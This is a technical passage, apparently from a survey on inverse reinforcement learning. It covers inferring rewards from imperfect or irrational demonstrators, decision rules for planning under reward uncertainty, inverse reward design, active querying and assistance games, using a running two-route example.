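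Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how mistaken assumptions about a demonstrator's irrationality affect reward inference in random MDPs and a simulated driving task. They compared an observer who knew the demonstrator's type of irrationality with one who always assumed noisy but rational choice. The wrong assumption affected inference far more than the type of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because the reward at the top is too far ahead to consider. The observer who assumes rationality infers that the top reward can't be much larger than the bottom one.

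They also found that irrationality sometimes helps an observer who knows about it. In the two-route example, an observer who knows that the traveller believes p is 0.3 can infer from a trip on the short route that C is at most 3.3. If the traveller were well informed, the observer could infer only that C is at most 30.

### Why behaviour can't separate reward from irrationality

A demonstrator's bias cannot always be inferred along with the reward, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. The noisy traveller took the long route on 88 per cent of trips at p = 0.1 and 27 per cent at p = 0.05. With an arrival reward of 10, those figures gave a C of 50. They fit a C of 10 equally well if the traveller overestimates every risk by a factor of three, because 3p × (10 + 10) is the same as p × (10 + 50). Observing the traveller on other roads would not distinguish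 the two explanations, as long as 3p is still a valid probability. Yet they lead to different plans whenever p is between 1/15 and 0.2.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even an observer who knows a person's whole policy can't rule out any reward function. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a decision rule, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. For every reward function, some decision rule produces the observed policy.

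| Explanation | Decision rule | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does in each state, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does in each state, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent | Do what the person does, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |

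All three pairs of decision rule and reward function predict the person's actions perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these pairs, though they look contrived, are about as simple as an explanation can be. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both parts of the pair. Scientists' usual practice of preferring the simplest explanation therefore does not rule these pairs out.

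A few extra lines of code can turn any correct explanation into the policy by applying its decision rule to its reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three explanations in the table consists of the policy plus a few lines, so the true explanation can't be shorter than any of them by more than a small constant. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

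The claim that the true explanation is longer is only a conjecture, but even without it, simplicity can't distinguish a person's reward function from its exact opposite. We can reverse both parts of any sensible explanation, the reward function and the rule for choosing, so that the traveller loves accidents and always picks the route they like least. The reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs to the program.

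The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single character. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the result. Requiring the decision rule and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but not others that divide the complexity more evenly.

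Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, if any reward function could be the true one, every policy risks at least half of the largest possible regret. For example, a planner choosing between two routes risks exactly half by tossing a coin and all of it by always taking the same route.

### What can separate them

People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. One example is that people mostly try to get what they want and partly succeed, which rules out the anti-rational traveller. The result is therefore a serious objection to learning rewards and biases from behaviour with no other input, but not to methods that also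 assume a little about people. It is an open question how little they can assume. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour in several similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

Another option is to look for evidence beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand that only one unlikely holding can beat. Her opponent Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money, and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the better cards. Her action is the same either way, but her reasoning differs. Someone who could inspect the steps of her reasoning could tell which she wanted, provided they understood what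 each step represented.

The easiest way to get extra evidence about the traveller is to ask them how dangerous they think the short route is. If they say 30 per cent, the observer can use 0.3 in the calculation. This also relies on the normative assumption that people report their beliefs fairly accurately, but many observers would accept that more readily than the assumption that travellers know the true p.

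Partial knowledge of a bias also helps. Suppose the observer knows only that the traveller overestimates risks by a factor of between one and three. At p = 0.1, a long trip by an otherwise rational traveller shows that C is at least 3.3, and a short trip shows that C is at most 30. These limits are wide, but they hold for every bias in the range.

### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

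Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors the standard behaviour models tolerate. They use two tests. The easier one requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the harder one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
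|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Noisy choice between actions | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | A wrong temperature |

Suppose a traveller with a C of 50 picks the better route 60 per cent of the time, however much better it is. Under the noisy model with a temperature of 1, odds of 1.5 wrongly imply a small difference in value, which at p = 0.1 gives an estimated C of about 34. That is still above the break-even penalty of 30, so the planner correctly takes the long route. On a road with p = 0.08, however, the break-even penalty is 40, and the planner would wrongly take the short route.

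The traveller who triples every risk doesn't meet the condition in the table, because with a C of 10 they take the worse route on most trips at p = 0.1. More generally, none of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities under either test. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a slight error in these would give a reward with similar optimal policies. To check this, their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures how wrong an inferred reward is, using a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they are as different as possible. They prove that with even the slightest error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they consider very large.

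This happens for the same reason that a reward can fail to transfer to a slightly different road. Large bonuses and penalties that cancel out at the value of p the observer assumes may not cancel out at the true value.

This worst case requires a reward function that can take almost any form. If C is the only unknown, a small error in p does little harm. An observer who believes that p is 0.11 when it is 0.1 concludes from a long trip that C is at least 26.4 instead of at least 30. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in the 2023 paper that their negative results may not hold when the reward must belong to a restricted class.

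An observer who estimates a policy from a limited number of trips will inevitably make small errors. A behaviour model can tolerate such errors only if very different rewards always lead to noticeably different policies. No continuous model has this property, and both noisy models are continuous. For example, at a temperature of 1, the traveller takes the long route on 50.25 per cent of trips if it is better by 0.01, and on 49.75 per cent if it is worse by 0.01. An observer would need about 160,000 trips to be reasonably sure which route is better.

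As Skalse and Abate point out, the proof demonstrates a problem only when the rewards are close to zero, which is unlikely in practice. Their distance also ignores the size of rewards, so this mistake counts as the worst possible, although it loses the traveller only 0.01 in reward per trip. The result about small errors in the policy is therefore less worrying than the one about transition probabilities, where the loss can be large.

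### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues also begin with a negative result. For any record of behaviour in a problem with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the assumed model in every state, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by more than half the largest possible squared error. This demonstrator departs from the model only in the probabilities of the exact actions in the record, and Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to deviate in this way.

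Their positive result requires behaviour to change smoothly with the reward. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. The precise condition, *strong log-concavity*, says that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters change. The average squared error in those parameters is then at most

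(2/c) × the average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour,

where the average covers the states the demonstrator visits, and the divergence is of the Kullback–Leibler type. Improving the behaviour model therefore lowers the limit on the error.

The limit can be useful or nearly worthless, depending on c. Suppose a noisy traveller at p = 0.1 takes the long route on 83 per cent of trips, whereas the assumed model with the correct C would give 88 per cent. The divergence is about 0.01. If C must lie between 10 and 50, and the traveller's real choices change as smoothly as the model's, the formula limits the typical error in C to about 4.4, and the actual error is 4.1. If C could be as high as 100, where the traveller's choices hardly depend on C, the limit is about 47.

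Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the demonstrator's error about the transition probabilities or the discount factor. This result seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's, but Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which removes the ambiguity behind the worst cases. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption rarely holds, that Hong and colleagues don't establish when to expect log-concavity, and that two sets of parameters can be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity, and they warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could cause catastrophic mistakes.

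Their experiments support the more optimistic view for problems with one unknown number. In three grid worlds with lava, the observer had to infer the reward at the goal from simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or underestimated the 30 per cent chance of slipping. In a spacecraft-landing game, it had to infer the position of the landing pad. In both settings, small errors in the behaviour model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

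Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people and treated it as the true human behaviour. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this policy, the inferred position became more accurate, with no sudden large errors. This result is encouraging, but a reward with many unknown parts is much more open to the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe.

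### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

An observer may not know why a demonstrator makes mistakes but still have some idea of how serious they are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), someone declares a bound εₖ on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible value. The feasible reward set then contains every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds.

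In the two-route example, suppose that p = 0.1 and one traveller takes the long route with a declared bound of 1. The short route can be better by at most 1, so C is at least 20. If another traveller takes the short route with the same bound, C is at most 40. An observer who assumed both travellers were perfectly rational would conclude that C is exactly 30.

In a general MDP, each bound becomes a linear constraint. Values V(s) that satisfy the inequalities of the dual linear programme are an upper limit on what any policy can earn, so the condition for demonstrator k is

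(1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) V(s) − Σₛ,ₐ dₖ(s, a) R(s, a) ≤ εₖ.

Standard software can search for values of the unknowns, R and V, that satisfy the conditions for all demonstrators at once. Multiplying the rewards by 10 would also multiply the shortfalls by 10, so the bounds make sense only if the rewards have a fixed scale. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1.

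Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, and it shrinks the set if the new person spends enough time doing things that no earlier demonstrator did. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used ten combinations of state and action, and the new one spends 20 per cent of the time on others. A bound below 0.2/10 = 0.02 then excludes at least one reward that fitted before.

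The set can identify the best policy even if no demonstrator comes close to it. Suppose the planner knows that the long route is worth 4 and the short one 2, but doesn't know the value of a third, scenic route. The only demonstrator takes the short route, with a declared bound of 2. If the scenic route were worth more than 4, the demonstrator would fall short by more than 2. The planner can therefore conclude that no route is better than the long one. With a bound of 3, the scenic route could be worth up to 5, so a planner who takes the long route could lose up to 1.

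Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For each misleading reward, it requires a demonstrator who, even under that reward, does worse than the truly best policy by nearly the full declared bound. Any further advantage that the misleading reward gives to another policy then pushes the demonstrator's shortfall over the bound, which rules out that reward.

The set usually still contains many rewards, including one that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators do best on average compared with a deliberately poor baseline policy.

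Tests of the method used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent between squares. In one version, the first demonstrator knew about one portal, the next about two, and so on up to an expert who knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew about a different single portal. The score is the gap, measured by the inferred reward, between the truly optimal policy and the best possible policy, so 0 is perfect.

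| Demonstrators | Method | Score with 1 demonstrator | Score with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly expert | Declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly expert | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy hardly improved when each demonstrator knew only one portal. It fits a single reward to everyone's behaviour combined, and for any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators behaved as if it didn't exist.

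A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems solved by writing a series of calls to five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a dummy call in place of the others. Kim and colleagues then checked how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. With declared bounds, this rose from 63.7 per cent with one demonstrator to 75.2 per cent with five, averaging 70.2 per cent. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its poor baseline consisted entirely of dummy calls and so gave it direct evidence that they are bad, which the maximum-entropy method lacked.

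The guarantees assume that no declared bound is too tight, and Kim and colleagues don't test what happens when one is. In the two-route example, suppose C is 50 and a demonstrator takes the short route at p = 0.1, which falls short by 2. A declared bound of 1 limits C to at most 40, which excludes the true value. The data don't reveal the error, and the planner will confidently take the short route on a road with p = 0.07, where the long one is slightly better. Sometimes the error is detectable, as with the scenic route, where a bound of 1 leaves no feasible reward because the long route alone beats the demonstrator's choice by 2.

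If the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while monitoring performance and how badly the solution violates the constraints. A bound that is too loose makes the conclusions less precise but not false. If the declared bound were 3 instead of 2, for example, the planner would conclude that C is at most 60, which is still true.

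## Choosing a policy while several rewards remain possible

After one long trip at p = 0.1, Bayesian inference left the planner with probabilities of 0.056, 0.472 and 0.472 that the penalty C is 10, 100 or 350. Suppose the planner must now choose a route on a safer road, where p is 0.02. The short route is then worth 7.8 − 0.02C, and the long one is still worth 4. The table also gives each route's *regret*, the value lost by taking it instead of the better route.

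| | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.056 | 0.472 | 0.472 |
| Value of the short route | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Value of the long route | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Regret of the short route | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Regret of the long route | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0 |

Neither route is best under all three penalties, so the planner needs a rule for weighing them.

### Average value, worst case and largest regret

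The crudest rule is to pick any reward that fits the behaviour and plan as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli call this the best-case approach, because it works if the chosen reward is right. Here the planner takes the short route if it picks C = 100 and the long one if it picks C = 350. Choosing the most probable reward hardly helps, since C = 350 is more probable than C = 100 by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

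A planner that maximises expected value uses all three probabilities. The short route is worth 0.056 × 7.6 + 0.472 × 5.8 + 0.472 × 0.8 = 3.54 on average, so the planner takes the long one. Averaging the penalties first leads to the same choice, because the mean C is about 213, above the break-even penalty of 190. This method works in any MDP, because the value of a policy is proportional to the sum of occupancy times reward, and the occupancy doesn't depend on which reward is true. If the planner will learn nothing more about the reward, it can replace the posterior with its mean and solve one ordinary planning problem.

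The worst-case rule compares the lowest value each route could have, which is 0.8 for the short route and 4 for the long one, and again picks the long route. It ignores probabilities, so it would make the same choice even if C = 350 had a one-in-a-million chance. It also depends on something that can't be inferred from behaviour. Suppose the candidate with C = 10 included a fixed charge of 10 on every trip. The traveller would behave as before, but under that candidate the short route would be worth −2.4 and the long one −6, so the worst-case rule would switch to the short route. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, conclude from examples like this that a worst-case planner has to compare rewards with some reference point.

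Regret measures how far a policy's value falls below the best value under the same reward, so a fixed charge cancels out. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimising the largest regret, though he didn't endorse the idea, and *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies it to MDPs. The short route's largest regret is 3.2 and the long route's is 3.6, so this rule picks the short route. If the planner drops C = 10 from the list, the long route's largest regret falls to 1.8 and the rule picks the long route. The choice therefore depends on whether the list includes a candidate with a probability of 5.6 per cent, and it would still depend on that if the probability were 0.01 per cent.

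The planner can do better on this measure by choosing its route at random. If it takes the short route with probability 0.53, its expected regret is about 1.69 under both C = 10 and C = 350, and lower under C = 100. This maximum is roughly half the largest regret of either route alone.

These rules also settle the two cases that an exactly optimal traveller's trip left open. If the traveller took the long route at p = 0.1, C is at least 30, and the choice at p = 0.02 depends on the highest C the planner considers possible. Under the worst-case rule, the planner chooses the long route if this limit exceeds 190. Under the regret rule without coin tosses, the limit must exceed 350. The same is true under expected value if the planner considers every C in the range equally likely. If the traveller took the short route at p = 0.1, C is between 0 and 30, and the planner chooses the long route at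 p = 0.2 under all three rules.

### Limiting the bad tail

A planner may care about the average and still want protection against the worst possibilities. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let it maximise

λ × expected value + (1 − λ) × conditional value at risk,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. The *conditional value at risk* is the average value over the worst part of the posterior, for example the worst 5 per cent. At λ = 1 the planner simply maximises expected value, and at λ = 0 only the bad tail matters.

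At p = 0.02 the planner takes the long route for every λ, because that route scores higher on both terms. At p = 0.015 each route scores higher on one term. The short route is worth 4.66 on average but only 2.6 in the worst 5 per cent of the posterior, where C is 350 throughout. At this p the planner takes the short route if λ is above 0.68.

Bankers often use a simpler measure, *value at risk*, which here is the value a policy reaches or exceeds with 95 per cent probability. It does not measure how bad the remaining 5 per cent of cases are. Suppose at p = 0.02 the planner moves one percentage point of probability from C = 350 to C = 5,000. The short route's value at risk stays at 0.8, but its conditional value at risk falls from 0.8 to −17.8.

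Value at risk is also NP-hard to optimise, which means that nobody has a method that solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most theorists believe that none exists. Conditional value at risk is much easier, because it equals the maximum over σ of

σ − E[max(0, σ − value)] / (1 − α),

with α = 0.95 for the worst 5 per cent. The planner draws a sample of rewards from the posterior and adds one variable to the usual linear programme for each of them, to represent the shortfall below σ. Everything else is already linear in the occupancy measure. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

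In one example, a factory must decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and the risk grows with the machine's age. A planner that maximises expected value never replaces the parts, whereas one that optimises only for the worst 1 per cent of cases always replaces them in the oldest of the four states and sometimes in the two before it. Intermediate values of λ greatly improve results in the worst cases while lowering expected value only a little.

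A second example shows that two cautious planners can choose different routes. A demonstrator crosses a grid of white and red cells and avoids the red ones, but the planner can't tell from the demonstration how bad red is. From the top right corner, the quickest way out leads through red cells. A planner that protects its own worst-case value cuts through one red cell, because white cells may be bad too and a long detour crosses many of them. A planner that protects the margin between its own value and the demonstrator's avoids red entirely, because the demonstrator took no risk with red either. The designer therefore has to choose which quantity the agent protects as well as how cautious it is.

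### Averaging over every reward that fits

A planner with a feasible reward set and no prior knowledge must decide how much weight to give each reward. Lazzati and Metelli propose minimising the average regret over the set. This gives the same policy as planning with the mean reward, because the best value under each reward doesn't depend on the policy the planner chooses. They call this mean the *reward centroid*, and it depends on the weights.

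Lazzati and Metelli object that the uniform prior, which Ramachandran and Amir suggested for this case, favours some behaviours over others. If a planner considers every C from 0 to 1,000 equally likely, then before watching anyone it assigns a 97 per cent probability to an optimal traveller taking the long route at p = 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in general MDPs, too, a uniform prior can make one policy more likely than another solely because of the problem's structure.

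Their alternative prior limits the optimal values and the advantages of the actions instead of the rewards. Under this prior, every deterministic policy is equally likely to be the one an optimal demonstrator follows. The centroid then assigns a reward of 1 to the action the demonstrator took in each state they visited and 0 to every other action there. In the other states, it assigns 1/A to each of the A actions. For a demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model, the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. The planner can estimate both versions directly from the record, without using a transition model or solving any planning problem.

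The first formula gives almost the same reward as the one described earlier that makes an agent repeat the old actions in a new environment. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the controls on a simulated ten-by-ten grid, agents that planned with the centroid likewise repeated the demonstrator's actions as far as they could. In the two-route example, such an agent would take the long route even if the short one became perfectly safe.

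The centroid is therefore a sensible default for a planner who knows nothing about how rewards relate to one another. Most planners know something, for instance that a step carries the same penalty on every road, and they do better by averaging only over what they don't know. Although the new prior treats all policies equally in the demonstrator's environment, it may not do so in the one where the agent will act.

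### How hard each rule is to compute

The expected-value rule takes the least computation, because after finding the mean reward the planner has only one ordinary MDP to solve. The worst-case rule takes just as little when each state and action has its own range of possible rewards, because the planner can use the lowest reward in each range and plan as usual.

Uncertain transition probabilities make the worst case harder to find, because the worst outcome of an action depends on the values of the states it leads to. If the uncertainty is separate for each state and action, the Bellman equation still works with a minimum inside it:

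V(s) = maxₐ min [R + γ Σₛ′ P(s′) V(s′)],

where the minimum runs over the rewards R and probabilities P that are possible for that state and action. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, proved that a version of policy iteration solves this in strongly polynomial time for a fixed discount factor, if each transition probability may differ from an estimate by at most a given amount.

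In October 2026, Zhong and Ye (2026) extended this to many other kinds of uncertainty in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They also showed how to write the problem as a single linear programme, for any separate uncertainty in rewards and transitions that linear constraints can describe. The programme encodes the successive steps of policy iteration, and its size is polynomial for a fixed discount factor. They pointed out that a strongly polynomial algorithm for this whole class would also give one for linear programming, which was then an open problem. According to Kalai, the linear programming algorithm that OpenAI published in November solves that problem. Applied to Zhong and Ye's programme, it solves the whole class in strongly polynomial time for a fixed discount factor.

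These results require this separation. Zhong and Ye show that if uncertainty is separate only between states, so that the outcomes of two actions in one state may depend on each other, the best policy can involve irrational probabilities even when all the inputs are rational numbers. No linear programme with rational coefficients can produce such a policy.

Minimising regret is harder because the planner can't do it one step at a time. If each step were handled separately, the worst case could combine C = 10 at one step with C = 350 at the next, giving a total loss that no single reward produces. Regan and Boutilier keep the reward consistent by alternating between two problems. The first finds the policy that minimises the largest regret over a short list of rewards. The second finds the reward under which that policy has the most regret and adds it to the list.

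In the two-route example, a planner that starts with the long route finds a regret of 3.6 at C = 10. With only that reward on the list, it switches to the short route, which has a regret of 3.2 at C = 350. With both rewards on the list, it uses the coin toss described above to choose a route. No penalty then gives a regret above 1.69, so the search ends. The second problem needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, so the exact method was practical only for small MDPs. An approximation without those variables was much faster and had an average error well under 10 per cent.

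Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, offers another algorithm for the same problem and treats its known intractability as the main obstacle. Two papers from August 2026 show how hard it is to minimise regret when the transitions are uncertain. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that minimising the largest regret over a finite list of MDPs is NP-hard. The proof encodes a logical formula as a planning problem. Each state represents a variable that the policy sets to true or false, and each MDP tests one clause of the formula. A policy with no regret in any of the MDPs exists only if some assignment satisfies every clause, and deciding whether one does is a classic NP-hard problem. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising regret remains NP-hard even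 when the uncertainty is separate for each state and action, which is the case where the worst-case rule is tractable.

### The stated reward as evidence

A planner can face the same uncertainty even when someone has written down a reward function, because the designer may have left something out. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through any lava on its way.

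*Inverse reward design* treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about the one she wants. It assumes that she chose a reward that works well in the environment she had in mind. The probability that she writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × the average true reward of the behaviour it produces in the design environment),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true reward.

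Suppose a designer of the two-route example leaves out the hazard, which amounts to setting C to 0. If the design road was perfectly safe, the agent would have behaved equally well whatever the true C was, so the omission is no evidence about C and the posterior equals the prior. If the design road had p = 0.1, the agent would have taken the short route and ended in the hazard on one trip in ten. A designer whose true C was 350 would be unlikely to accept that, so the omission is evidence that C is small.

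The exact posterior takes a lot of computation, because the planner has to solve a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In one they used a sample of possible rewards, and in the other they applied maximum-entropy IRL as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produces.

They tested the method on grids where the design map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test map. In the easier tests, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In one of these tests, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain on the design map but different readings for lava, which one of them registered as the target. In the harder tests, the robot received 50 noisy measurements of each square and had no feature for lava.

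If the weight on lava is as likely to be positive as negative, its mean is zero, and a robot that maximizes expected reward drives through it. The robots therefore planned for the worst case among rewards sampled from the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than using one worst reward for the whole trip. A small sample may not contain a single reward function that gives every terrain a low weight, but for each terrain it probably contains one that gives that terrain a low weight.

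The robots entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally, both in the easier tests and when Alice based her reward on the raw measurements. The task was much harder for all the methods when she first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The results probably overstate the method's performance slightly, since the researchers selected the planning rule in a preliminary comparison on the easier versions of the task. They also tested the method only with Alice, a simulated designer whose errors followed a simple model.

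A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as the giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to using the posterior well.

### Asking before choosing

If the planner can find out C before it chooses, the mean reward is no longer enough. With the original posterior and p = 0.02, a planner that learns C takes the short route when C is 10 or 100 and the long one when C is 350. Its average value is

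0.056 × 7.6 + 0.472 × 5.8 + 0.472 × 4 = 5.05,

compared with 4 for a planner that has to choose without asking. The answer is therefore worth 1.05, slightly more than the cost of one step. A planner that had replaced the posterior with its mean of 213 would see no benefit in asking, because it would treat C as known.

Asking whether C is above 190 is also worth 1.05, because the planner only has to choose a route and doesn't need the exact penalty. Asking whether C is above 50 is worth just 0.20, because the planner would change its route only if the answer were no.

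Regan and Boutilier ask whether the reward for one state and action is at least some number. They choose a reward that has a wide range of possible values and affects the value of either the policy with the smallest worst-case regret or the policy that could beat it by the most. The question splits that range in half. On 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, this method found a policy with zero worst-case regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point, the ranges still had 68 per cent of their original total width, because finding the policy didn't require narrowing most of them much.

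They also tested a computing centre that shares resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. After 200 questions the largest possible regret was almost zero, and the planner had asked about only 12 per cent of the combinations. When the worst-case policy guided the questions instead, the planner asked about 68 per cent of them and did worse. A simulated user answered every question correctly in both tests. A person may find such questions hard, particularly because people can easily confuse the immediate reward for a state with the value of what it leads to, and the method doesn't deal with that problem.

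The agent can also ask for an action instead of a number. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) have the agent ask what to do in the state where its current policy might lose the most. They measure this by calculating the loss in each state for many rewards drawn from the posterior and taking its value at risk. In one of their grids, an agent starting anywhere on the right-hand side has to cross a blue cell. A method that asks wherever the best action is most uncertain keeps asking about those states, although the answers can't help the agent avoid blue. The risk-aware method asks about yellow cells instead, which the agent can avoid.

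With this method, the robot stops asking once the possible loss is below a chosen limit in every state. In a variant, the person marks the good and bad parts of a path the robot shows them. An older method learnt more from each such path but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the new method. The stopping rule is only as reliable as the posterior, so a robot with the wrong behaviour model may stop asking too soon.

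### Assistance games

So far the person has answered questions and the agent has acted. In an *assistance game*, both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea under that name. It also proved that a person who acts as if they were alone generally does not do what is best for the pair, because it can be worth giving up some reward to show the agent what matters.

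They also showed that finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a *partially observable MDP*, in which the agent can't see part of the state, in this case the reward. The agent keeps a probability for each possible reward, called its *belief*, and plans as if the belief were part of the state. In the two-route example, the agent can take the long route for 4, take the short route for an average of 3.54, or ask first for 5.05 minus the cost of asking. It should ask whenever that cost is below 1.05. The agent doesn't need a separate rule for when to ask, because it can plan a question like any other action that changes its belief.

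Sometimes the agent can learn the reward only by waiting. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies games in which the agent learns the true reward at a known time and nothing about it before then. The best policy balances the expected reward before that time against the ability to pursue many different rewards afterwards. If the traveller would learn C by waiting at the fork for one step, waiting is worth 5.05 − 1 = 4.05, slightly more than setting out on the long route at once.

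This flexibility makes planning much harder. Even with three possible penalties, there are infinitely many possible beliefs about which one is correct. In the original formulation, each decision also has to specify what the person would do under every possible reward. With two actions and three rewards there are 2³ = 8 such rules, and with 20 rewards there are more than a million. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor. Because the person knows the reward, their planner can work out the person's best action separately for each possible reward. It still has to plan over beliefs, and most experiments had only around ten possible goals.

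*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong one subtracts 1. The researchers first tried PPO, a standard learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly by trial and error. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learnt to build almost nothing.

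In their own method, one neural network predicts the rewards and the person's next action, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's move. The table gives averages from tests with a simulated person on 1,000 houses that were not in the training data.

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
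| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also learnt from corrections. When it built walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra row. In a study with real players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. This is good evidence that planning over an enormous number of goals is feasible when the goals have a clear structure. However, the assistant knew exactly how the reward depended on the plan and had trained on similar houses, and a planner that has to learn what counts as a hazard has neither advantage.

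Exact solutions are possible for some smaller games. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At a certain point, shape A requires the next block at the side, while shape B allows it at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that the person is working alone and starts with probability b for shape A, a block at the side raises this to at most

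2b / (1 + b).

For b = 0.2 that is one third, so the robot still expects shape B and puts its own block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that the shape is B and finishes it. Someone who wants shape A therefore can't stop the robot from building shape B, however reliably they act.

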